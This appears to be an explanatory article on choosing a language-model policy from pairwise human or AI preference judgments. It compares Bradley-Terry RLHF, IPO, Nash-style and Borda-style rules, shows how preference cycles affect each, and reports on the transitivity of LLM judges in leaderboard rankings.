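# Choosing a Policy from Pairwise Preferences: Fixed-Opponent Win Rate, Nash Equilibrium and Maximal Lotteries

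## Choosing a policy from pairwise comparisons

Choosing a policy from pairwise preferences means turning many judgments of the form "this response is better than that one" into a single rule for responding. Developers face this problem when training language models. They rely on such judgments because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write down in advance what makes an answer good. Voting theorists have studied the same kind of problem, how to pick a winner from head-to-head contests, since the eighteenth century, and game theorists have a standard way of choosing when no single option beats all the others. The available methods give different results mainly when judges disagree about which response is best, and they differ most when the judges' combined preferences form a cycle.

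### Prompts, responses and judges

A prompt x is the text a model has to answer, which can be a single question or the whole history of a conversation. A response y is the complete text the model returns. A policy π gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A language model is a policy, since it can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Most of the arguments about choosing a policy need only one fixed prompt, so x can usually be left out of the notation.

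Comparison data come from showing a judge two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways of doing this. In an early Anthropic interface, a worker held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies on an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so workers could not record a tie, and training used only which reply they preferred, not how strongly. Five-point scales with a tie in the middle are also common. Public websites such as Arena collect votes from visitors, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar service that the French government runs to collect judgments from a mainly French-speaking public. The judge may also be another language model. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent.

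For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns. The participant then named a winner or declared a tie on five questions. About 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety.

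One can estimate the preference probability P(y ≻ y') from data like these. This is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y' for the given prompt. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, then P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, and any response has probability 1/2 against itself. The margin of y over y' is P(y ≻ y') minus P(y' ≻ y), so a preference probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.2.

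This number describes a particular population of judges and may be different for another. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

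A probability of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the judges firmly prefer y and the rest firmly prefer y', or that every judge wavers and picks y six times in ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that standard training methods assume the second case, treating disagreement as noise around a shared truth. They add that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which in effect rounds 0.6 up to 1.

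The same idea extends from responses to whole policies. The win rate P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π', averaged over prompts. For a single prompt,

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, count π as winning against π' when this figure is at least 1/2. Win rates have a strong claim to be the right currency here: *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that some form of win rate against a chosen opponent is the only evaluation of a policy that rests on preference data alone. That still leaves someone to choose the opponent.

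### Scores, rewards and the standard recipe

Most training methods avoid working with the full table of preference probabilities and fit a simpler description, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response one score, r(y), and derives the preference probability from the difference between two scores:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(η [r(y) − r(y')]), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The number η measures how strongly a user's choices depend on the scores. When η is near zero, the user chooses almost at random, and when it is large, the user nearly always chooses the response with the higher score. Reward-model training usually sets η to 1. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

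Munos and colleagues give an example of how restrictive the Bradley-Terry model is. Suppose y₂ beats y₁ with probability 9/10 (odds of 9 to 1) and y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 (odds of 2 to 1). Under Bradley-Terry, y₂ must then beat y₃ with probability 9/11 (odds of 4.5 to 1), regardless of how judges answer when they compare the two. The model also can't represent three responses that beat each other in a circle, because the first would need a higher score than the second, the second a higher score than the third, and the third a higher score than the first.

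Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using these scores, in three steps outlined by Lambert. Developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, typically a language model with an added output that returns a single number. They fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the judge preferred and y⁻ the one that lost. This makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. Finally, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its expected score. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the template for the original ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. RLHF is now one stage of training, alongside instruction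 tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but still derive their training loss from Bradley-Terry.

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the judges, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards responses that score well for bad reasons. The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after instruction tuning. The objective becomes

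maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π shifts towards responses that π_ref seldom produces. If the policy can take any form at all, the best choice has π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ). The weight τ matters a great deal. Take two responses that π_ref produces equally often, with scores that correspond to a 60–40 preference at η = 1. With τ = 1 the trained policy splits its probability between them 60 to 40, and with τ = 0.1 the split is about 98 to 2. Halpern and colleagues warn for this reason that a weak penalty can magnify small errors in the learned scores.

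### When preferences run in a circle

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head, with a preference probability above 1/2 in each pairing. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses this strict definition, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also allows the winner to tie with some of its rivals. There can be at most one strict Condorcet winner. A preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can prevent one from existing. If A, B and C are the only options, there is no Condorcet winner, but in a larger set an option outside the cycle can still be one.

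It is tempting to blame cycles on confused judges. Whether individual people have cyclic preferences is an old dispute, and Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, argues that such preferences arise naturally when someone weighs several criteria at once or cannot quite tell similar options apart. But a group can have a cycle even if none of its members do. Nicolas de Condorcet pointed this out in 1785, and the observation is now known as Condorcet's paradox. Munos and colleagues give a version with three judges who each score three responses:

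| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Every judge has a consistent ranking. Judge 1, for instance, puts y₃ first, y₁ second and y₂ last. Yet judges 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, judges 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and judges 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. A randomly drawn judge therefore prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 2/3, and the same is true for y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁. Asking more people of the same three kinds would not remove the cycle, because sampling error does not cause it.

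Policies can also form a cycle when the judges all agree. Suppose there are nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, and every judge prefers the higher number. Policy π₁ picks evenly among {2, 4, 9}, π₂ among {1, 6, 8}, and π₃ among {3, 5, 7}. There are nine equally likely pairings between π₁ and π₂. The 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, and the 9 beats all three, so π₁ wins five of the nine. The same count gives π₂ a win rate of 5/9 against π₃, and π₃ a win rate of 5/9 against π₁. This is the old puzzle of non-transitive dice, in which each die in a set tends to roll higher than the next, and the last tends to roll higher than the first.

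So policies can form a cycle even when everyone ranks the individual responses in the same order. This happens because a win rate ignores the margin of each win, so 9 over 8 counts as much as 9 over 1. Comparing the policies by their average number instead removes the cycle, because all three average 5. Klimenko shows more generally that when the strength of a preference is the difference between two scores, comparing groups reduces to comparing their average scores, which cannot produce a cycle.

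In this example, however, response 9 is a Condorcet winner, so a policy that always produced it would beat the other three policies. The cycle is therefore a much smaller problem for someone who can put all the probability on a single response than for someone who must choose among finished models or whose policy is constrained. This solution is not available in Condorcet's cycle, because there the preferences among the responses themselves are cyclic.

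When preferences form a cycle, "choose the best policy" is an incomplete instruction. One can still rank the options by their average performance against a reference group, but Klimenko proves that under a cycle the relative order of at least two options depends on the group. Choosing a policy therefore requires a solution concept, which is a rule that selects one or more policies given the preference probabilities. One such rule maximises the average win rate against a fixed opponent. Another selects a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. The maximal lottery is a closely related concept from voting theory. How much the choice among these rules matters depends partly on how often real comparisons of language models cycle, which is an empirical question.

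### Two shared examples

Two small tables serve as test cases for every rule below. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

The five-voter table comes from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who imagine asking five people for their favourite colour. Two rank red (R) first, then green (G), then blue (B). The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| | R | G | B |
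|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **G** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The table has no cycle, and B is the Condorcet winner, though by a margin of only 0.2 over each rival. R beats G by a margin of 1, since all five voters prefer R. The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit this table, even though there is no cycle. B's equal margins over R and G would require R and G to have equal scores, but the unanimous preference for R over G would require an infinite gap between their scores.

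The three-response cycle has no Condorcet winner:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **C** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A beats B by a margin of 0.2, B beats C by 0.6, and C beats A by 0.4. The margins are deliberately unequal so that different rules can give different results. In Condorcet's version, all three responses are in the same position, so a rule that treats them alike can produce little except a tie. Win rates between policies can be calculated from the entries. For example, a policy that always gives A has a win rate of (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 against one that splits evenly between B and C.

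Condorcet's explanation does not account for this table. A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of such judges the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In this table they add up to 2.1. If the same judges answered all three pairs, at least one in ten of them would have to agree with all three statements.

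## Maximising win rate against a fixed opponent

The simplest way to turn a table of preference probabilities into a choice is to fix an opponent, μ, and look for the policy that beats it most often. The Borda score of a response y against μ, written P(y ≻ μ), is the probability that y beats a random draw from μ. A policy's win rate against μ is the average Borda score of the responses it gives. An average can't exceed its largest term, so with a finite list of responses the maximum win rate always exists, and a policy reaches it by always giving a response with the highest Borda score.

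### Identity Preference Optimization

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a training method built on this rule. It comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), who set it out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The objective is

maximise P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the comparison data. Whoever assembles the dataset therefore also picks the opponent, perhaps without meaning to. The best policy has π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ), which is the RLHF formula with the Borda score in place of the reward.

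IPO belongs to a family of objectives that apply a non-decreasing function to each preference probability p. The "identity" in its name means that it leaves p unchanged. If the function is instead the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective is the one RLHF uses. Azar and colleagues prefer the identity because log-odds have no upper limit. Suppose y beats y' every time, and both π_ref and μ give the two responses equally often. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between their scores must then be infinite, so the optimal RLHF policy always gives y, however heavy the KL penalty. Under IPO, the Borda scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and the optimal policy gives y with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

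This matters when data are scarce, since a response that judges prefer 80% of the time can easily win all of its three or four recorded comparisons. The problem is less severe in practice for RLHF because developers keep the reward model's scores from growing without limit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lacks that protection because it doesn't use a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues simulated a case with three responses and one recorded comparison per pair, in which one response won both of its comparisons. At every τ they tried, DPO ended up always giving that response, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

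IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each recorded comparison, training pushes the quantity

log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − log[π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)]

towards 1/(2τ), with a squared penalty for missing. It isn't obvious that this maximises an average win rate, because each term involves only one pair. But the quantity is a difference between two numbers, one for each response. Fitting such numbers by least squares, with each win coded as +1/(2τ) and each loss as −1/(2τ), gives every response its average result against μ. Up to a constant, that average is P(y ≻ μ)/τ, as the formula for the best policy requires. The argument relies on drawing both responses in each pair independently from μ.

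### What goes wrong under a cycle

In the three-response cycle, four natural opponents give the following win rates.

| Opponent | A | B | C | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | C |
| Always B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Always C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | B |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.467 | 0.567 | 0.467 | B |

Each row has a clear winner, but any of the three responses can win, depending on the opponent. A is best when the opponent gives B more than a third of the time and C less than a sixth. B is best when the opponent gives C more than a sixth of the time and A less than half. C is best when the opponent gives A more than half the time and B less than a third. All three tie at a win rate of 0.5 when the opponent gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

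No policy is the best reply to every opponent when the available responses form a three-way cycle. If a response y' beats y, then against an opponent that always gives y', y wins less than half the time and y' wins exactly half the time, so y isn't the best reply. A response that is the best reply to every opponent must therefore never lose head to head, but in a three-way cycle every response loses to one of the others. Mixing responses doesn't help, because a mixture is a best reply only if every response in it is.

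The best reply can depend on the opponent even when there is no cycle. In the five-voter table, B is the Condorcet winner, but R is the best reply to an opponent that always gives G, because R's win rate against G is 1 and B's is 0.6. B is still the best reply to itself, so a developer who has chosen B and compares other policies against it has no reason to switch. In the three-response cycle, each response is beaten by another, so a developer whose policy always gives the same response always has a reason to switch.

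A KL penalty weakens the policy's dependence on the opponent but doesn't remove it. With a uniform reference policy and a uniform opponent, the IPO policy gives B 36% of the time at τ = 1 and 58% at τ = 0.1. If the opponent always gives A instead, the policy at τ = 0.1 gives C 84% of the time. Rankings on leaderboards that score every model against one baseline likewise depend on the choice of baseline.

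### Ordinary RLHF is also an average over opponents

RLHF has no visible opponent, since it maximises a learned reward. But the distribution that supplied the comparison data serves as one. Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt, draws both responses in each pair independently from μ, and may give each response any score at all. With η = 1, fitting the reward model means minimising

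L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z μ(y) μ(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The proof that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, which Halpern and colleagues set out in their survey, takes three steps.

1. Consider how the loss changes as r(y) rises. Each other response z meets y in two terms of the sum, one for the cases where y wins and one for those where z wins. Let s = σ(r(y) − r(z)), the preference probability that the model predicts. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the two terms together contribute μ(y) μ(z) [(1 − P(y ≻ z)) s − P(y ≻ z)(1 − s)], which simplifies to μ(y) μ(z) [s − P(y ≻ z)].

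2. At the minimum these contributions add up to zero for every y that μ can produce. Dividing by μ(y) gives Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z μ(z) P(y ≻ z), and the right-hand side is P(y ≻ μ). The fitted model may get individual pairs wrong, but it predicts each response's average win rate exactly.

3. Define f(t) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(t − r(z)). This is the same function for every response, and it strictly increases with t. By step 2, f(r(y)) = P(y ≻ μ), so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

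The proof requires a finite minimum, which exists unless the responses can be split into two groups, one of which wins every comparison with the other. The proof does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. It also applies to DPO, because Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the minimum exists.

With the KL penalty, responses with higher Borda scores still have a higher ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of y. The same is true of IPO. Given the same data distribution, IPO and idealised RLHF rank responses in the same order by this ratio and differ only in how strongly they change the probabilities.

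In the five-voter table, the theorem makes R the winner, although B beats both rivals head to head. The traditional Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so R gets 7 points, B gets 6 and G gets 2. The corresponding win rates against a uniform opponent are 0.633, 0.567 and 0.3. Solving the equations in step 2 gives scores of about 0.31 for R, 0 for B and −1.24 for G. The fitted model therefore predicts that R beats B with probability 0.58, but B actually beats R with probability 0.6. More comparisons would not correct this, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

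Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and share their parameters across prompts, so they follow the Borda rule only approximately. Halpern and colleagues note that keeping only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting replaces the Borda rule with Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Copeland's rule puts B first in the five-voter table, with two wins to R's one, but leaves A, B and C tied in the three-response cycle.

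### Why the fitted reward changes with the data

The Borda score is an average over μ, so a different μ can produce a different ranking from the same judges. In the five-voter table, R's score minus B's is

0.4 μ(G) − 0.1 [μ(R) + μ(B)] = 0.5 μ(G) − 0.1.

R wins exactly when G makes up more than a fifth of the responses in the comparison data. Cutting G's share from a third to a tenth therefore changes the winner from R to B, even though no voter ranks G first and no one's opinion has changed. The same can happen by accident when a model words one answer in several ways. With one wording of G and three each of R and B, all equally common, G's share falls to a seventh and B wins.

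Munos and colleagues prove in general that if no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the preference table exactly, the differences between the fitted scores depend on the data distribution. This is because the model has to match every average win rate (step 2), and it does so with errors on individual pairs that cancel out. If one member of a pair that the model gets wrong becomes more common, the errors no longer cancel, so the old scores stop fitting. If Bradley-Terry does hold exactly, there are no errors to cancel, and every distribution over the same responses leads to the same scores.

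Munos and colleagues recommend learning a preference model instead, which takes two responses and predicts P(y ≻ y') directly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions don't depend on how often each response appeared. This helps when developers collect data in several rounds, because they can keep adding to the same model. But IPO's answer still depends on μ, because even a perfect preference model only gives the correct table, and someone has to choose the opponent over which to average it.

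### Reward and win probability can disagree

These difficulties disappear when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, provided the policy can take any form. *Preference learning made easy* proves that under Bradley-Terry a single solution maximises the win rate against every opponent, and that maximising any strictly increasing function of the preference probabilities gives the same solution. The optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, so it makes no difference how the gaps between scores are measured.

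The gaps start to matter when the policy is constrained. Munos and colleagues show this with the three responses from the earlier Bradley-Terry example, which have scores of 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃. Suppose the policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. It can then be a mixture m that gives y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third, a policy that always gives y₃, or any mixture of the two.

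The mixture has an expected reward of (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × log 9 = 0.732, while y₃ has a reward of log 2 = 0.693. A developer who maximises expected reward therefore chooses m. But y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 and y₂ with probability 2/11, so its win rate against m is

(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99,

or about 0.505. Judges slightly prefer the policy with the lower expected reward. The log-odds scale gives y₂ a great deal of credit for beating y₁ nine times in ten, whereas a win rate counts each comparison once, and m usually gives the weak y₁.

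The 50/99 margin is tiny, and the example shows only that the two objectives can differ. A strong KL penalty that holds the ratio of y₁ to y₂ near its reference value has much the same effect as the constraint, so the constraint is less artificial than it looks. The choice of opponent matters again. Against every policy the constraint permits, y₃ wins at least half the time, but against an outside opponent that always gives y₂, m has a win rate of 0.233 and y₃ only 0.182.

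### Retraining against the latest model

If the opponent matters, a natural response is to update it. Many developers already do something like this by repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the current model and training on them. Consider the three-response cycle without a KL penalty, starting from a model that always gives A. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Each new model beats the one before it, with win rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, but after three rounds the model always gives A again.

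In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens to IPO with a penalty. Their training loop has two settings, α and λ. At each round, the reference policy is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the current model and π_ref is the original reference. Setting α = 0 keeps the original reference, and α = 1 replaces it with the current model. The opponent is λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀, where π₀ is a fixed source of responses, so λ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current model.

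They first analyse a symmetric cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and π_ref and π₀ are both uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, meaning that a loop that starts there stays there. But if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1,

a loop that starts close to the uniform policy, though not exactly at it, keeps oscillating and never settles. For 60–40 majorities (a = 0.1), with the original reference and all data from the current model, this happens when τ is below about 0.058. With α = 0.9 the threshold rises to about 0.13. If the reference is always the latest model and any of the data come from it, the loop is unstable at every τ.

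The remedies follow from the same quantities: a heavier penalty, more data from a fixed source, or a reference that stays closer to the original. Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges to a single policy from any starting point, for any preference table, if

α + (λ/(2τ)) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1.

Here ‖P − 1/2‖ is the spectral norm of the table after subtracting 1/2 from every entry, which is the largest factor by which the resulting matrix can stretch a vector. It is about 0.374 for the three-response cycle. With the original reference and all data from the current model, any τ above 0.187 therefore guarantees convergence. Taking half the data from a fixed source lowers the threshold to about 0.094, while setting α to 0.5 raises it to 0.374. A loop that doesn't meet this condition may still converge. A heavier penalty also makes the final policy depend more on the reference.

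Chen and colleagues tested the theory on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored model responses on several qualities. They built tables of four responses and picked a quality at random for each pair to decide which response was better. This produced 118 tables with cycles, and on average the oscillations grew stronger as α or λ/τ increased. The result suggests that the instability isn't limited to the symmetric case. It is little evidence of how often real preferences cycle, since switching the criterion from pair to pair helps create cycles. The simulations also updated four probabilities rather than a language model.

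Oscillation during training doesn't by itself show that preferences are cyclic, because noisy preferences can also make repeated DPO unstable. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how an error in one round becomes part of the reference for the next, and later rounds can amplify it.

### When a fixed opponent is enough

A fixed opponent avoids these dynamics because the training target doesn't change, and the developer knows it in advance. IPO can train on comparisons collected once, without a second model to generate replies during training. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single minimum, provided that μ and π_ref can produce the same responses.

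The target is also right in some cases, such as when preferences are exactly Bradley-Terry and the policy is unconstrained. Chen and colleagues show that a weaker property, strong transitivity, is enough to rank responses correctly. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ordered so that, whenever i comes before j and j before k, P(i ≻ k) is at least as large as both P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k). An earlier response then does at least as well as a later one against every opponent, so no choice of μ can reverse their ranking. The five-voter table fails this test because B beats R, and R beats G with probability 1, but B beats G with probability only 0.6.

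When a Condorcet winner exists without strong transitivity, whether IPO ranks it first depends on the sampling distribution μ. There is always some μ that works, such as one that samples the winner nearly all the time, since the winner then scores about 1/2 and everything else scores less. In the five-voter table, it is enough to keep G's probability under μ below 1/5. But Chen and colleagues also prove that for any fixed μ there is a preference table whose Condorcet winner IPO does not rank first. A developer therefore needs some idea of the winner before choosing the data, or has to estimate the preferences first and adjust the sampling to fit.

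Sometimes the developer does want the average. A company replacing a particular model has a real opponent, and a cycle elsewhere in the table doesn't affect whether the new model beats the old one. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority backs. The five-voter table is an example, since two voters rank B last and nobody ranks R last. Choosing R is a defensible compromise, though critics of the rule object that it rewards blandness. How much average user welfare the rule can lose is a separate question.

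There is less evidence from training language models. Munos and colleagues trained several models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. A model trained against a fixed opponent, its own starting point, beat that opponent 94% of the time. A model trained by playing against itself beat the same starting point 98% of the time and the fixed-opponent model 79% of the time. These results favour self-play, but Munos and colleagues used the same untuned settings for all the methods that trained on the preference model. The KL penalty may also explain part of the gap, because when a model already wins almost every comparison, moving further from its reference can raise its win rate only slightly.

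*Preference learning made easy* reports experiments in which methods that maximise win rate directly did worse than their theory would suggest because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the design choices that affect which policy is optimal. A developer who switches to a better rule may therefore see no improvement if the new objective is harder to optimise.

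## Ranking language models against one baseline or against each other

The choice of opponent also matters when ranking existing policies. An evaluator can pick one baseline model, measure every other model's win rate against it and rank the models by the results. This is the fixed-opponent rule with the baseline as μ, and it needs only 19 pairings for 20 models. Alternatively, the evaluator can compare every pair of models and apply some rule to the whole table. That takes 190 pairings for 20 models, and the extra comparisons are worthwhile only if different baselines would produce different rankings.

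### The AlpacaEval experiment

The popular benchmark AlpacaEval uses a single baseline. A language model judges each model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4-Turbo's. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a single baseline is reliable. They took 20 models that were also ranked by human votes on Arena (then called Chatbot Arena) and had GPT-4-Turbo judge all 190 pairs. They asked the judge to name the better answer and converted the probabilities it gave the two names into a preference between 0 and 1. Language models often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so they showed each pair of answers in both orders, twice each, and averaged the four results.

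They also examined single instructions, using four trios of models and a second, weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They counted a violation whenever the three averaged preferences didn't fit any ranking, treating a preference from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. The figures in brackets come from a second count that drops this tie range and counts only full cycles as violations.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
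|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% (0.25%) | 21.37% (1.12%) |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% (1.24%) | 22.48% (0.25%) |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% (0.99%) | 22.86% (1.86%) |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.45% (2.86%) | 20.87% (1.99%) |

Most of the violations in the first count involve ties, and some would arise even with a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If A beats B with probability 0.52 and B beats C with probability 0.52, then under Bradley-Terry A beats C with probability 0.54. The first two results count as ties and the third as a win, which is a violation.

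Full cycles were much rarer, occurring at most 3% of the time for either judge. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when all three models were of similar quality.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of full cycles isn't a sign of good judgment. It tended to choose by position, so averaging the two orders left many of its preferences close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, then decided these close comparisons. Such a bias can keep the cycle rate low, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

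### How far the ranking depends on the baseline

Xu and colleagues then ranked the 20 models 20 times, with each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in every ranking. Any two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position on average. Sampling error probably explains part of this movement. A win rate measured on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so closely matched models can easily swap places.

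The ranking can also change without any cycle. For instance, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 0.50 against each other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.72 and GPT-4o had 0.68. Under Bradley-Terry, two evenly matched models would have the same win rate against any third model.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of language models and a Bradley-Terry fit gives each one a score. Because every pair is compared on the same instructions, the scores rank the models by their average win rate against all the others, by the same theorem that applies to reward models. The result is still a Borda ranking, but the baseline is now an even mixture of all the models in the pool, so adding several versions of one model can change the order of the others.

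The tournament's ranking agreed better with Arena's human votes than AlpacaEval's did. When both methods corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, the Spearman correlation, a measure of how closely two rankings match, was 96.4% for the tournament and 95.0% for AlpacaEval. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs the two rankings put in opposite orders, was 86.3% for the tournament and 82.1% for AlpacaEval. With 20 models, the tournament ordered 13 of the 190 pairs differently from Arena, and AlpacaEval 17. The length correction made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. Without it, the Spearman correlation was 85.4% for the tournament and 81.4% for AlpacaEval.

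Updating a full tournament takes many comparisons, because each new model has to be matched with every existing one. Xu and colleagues suggest matching a new model first with a random opponent, then repeatedly with the model whose current score is closest to its own. With M models in the tournament, each new one then needs only about log₂ M pairings, and the resulting rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament.

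### Why the models themselves formed no cycle

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were sometimes cyclic on single instructions, but when Xu and colleagues averaged over both response orders, they found no cycle in the overall results for any of the 1,140 trios of the 20 models. If a table has no three-way cycles and no exact ties, the models fall into a single order, and the top one is a Condorcet winner. The experiment is therefore evidence that a poor choice of baseline can reorder a leaderboard, but not that leaderboards need a special rule for cycles.

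Both findings can hold because a win rate is an average over instructions. Suppose that on 3% of instructions the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On the other 97%, A beats B and B beats C more often than not, and A beats C with probability p. A's overall win rate against C is then 0.97p, which falls below 1/2 only if p is below about 0.515. The cycle therefore disappears from the average unless A and C are almost equal on the other instructions. Cycles that run in opposite directions on different instructions also cancel out.

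Averaging over instructions can also create a cycle between models when no single instruction has one. For example, if the instructions fall into three equal groups, each with its own consistent ranking of the models, the averages can reproduce Condorcet's paradox. A leaderboard ranks whole models, so only cycles between whole models matter for it. In training, a policy can choose its response to each prompt separately, so cycles between responses to the same prompt matter. The absence of cycles between whole models is only weak evidence that there are none between responses.

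### The part played by position bias

The result for whole models depended on showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. When Xu and colleagues simulated using only one judgment per comparison, with the answers in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Position bias can cause cycles. If a judge always prefers the first answer and the order is random, its preference for each pair is effectively a coin toss, so a quarter of trios form a cycle. Averaging over both orders turns all of this judge's preferences into ties. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced violations of transitivity on single instructions by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased them because it produced so many ties.

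Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is an important cause of these violations but not the only one. Their most closely matched trio (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4) provides little evidence of another cause. On 217 of the 805 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences for all three pairs were the same in both orders, and only one of those instructions produced a cycle. The other 588 produced 22. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the 22, because a judge is more likely both to change its verdict with the order and to produce a cycle when answers are nearly equal in quality.

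Changes to the judge's instructions helped little. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step made it more consistent across orders but raised the number of full cycles in this trio from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria left the number at 23.

### Newer judges and human voters

GPT-4-Turbo dates from November 2023, so these results come from judges about three years old. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a higher figure, 10.8%, with Llama 3 8B, a small model from April 2024, as the judge.

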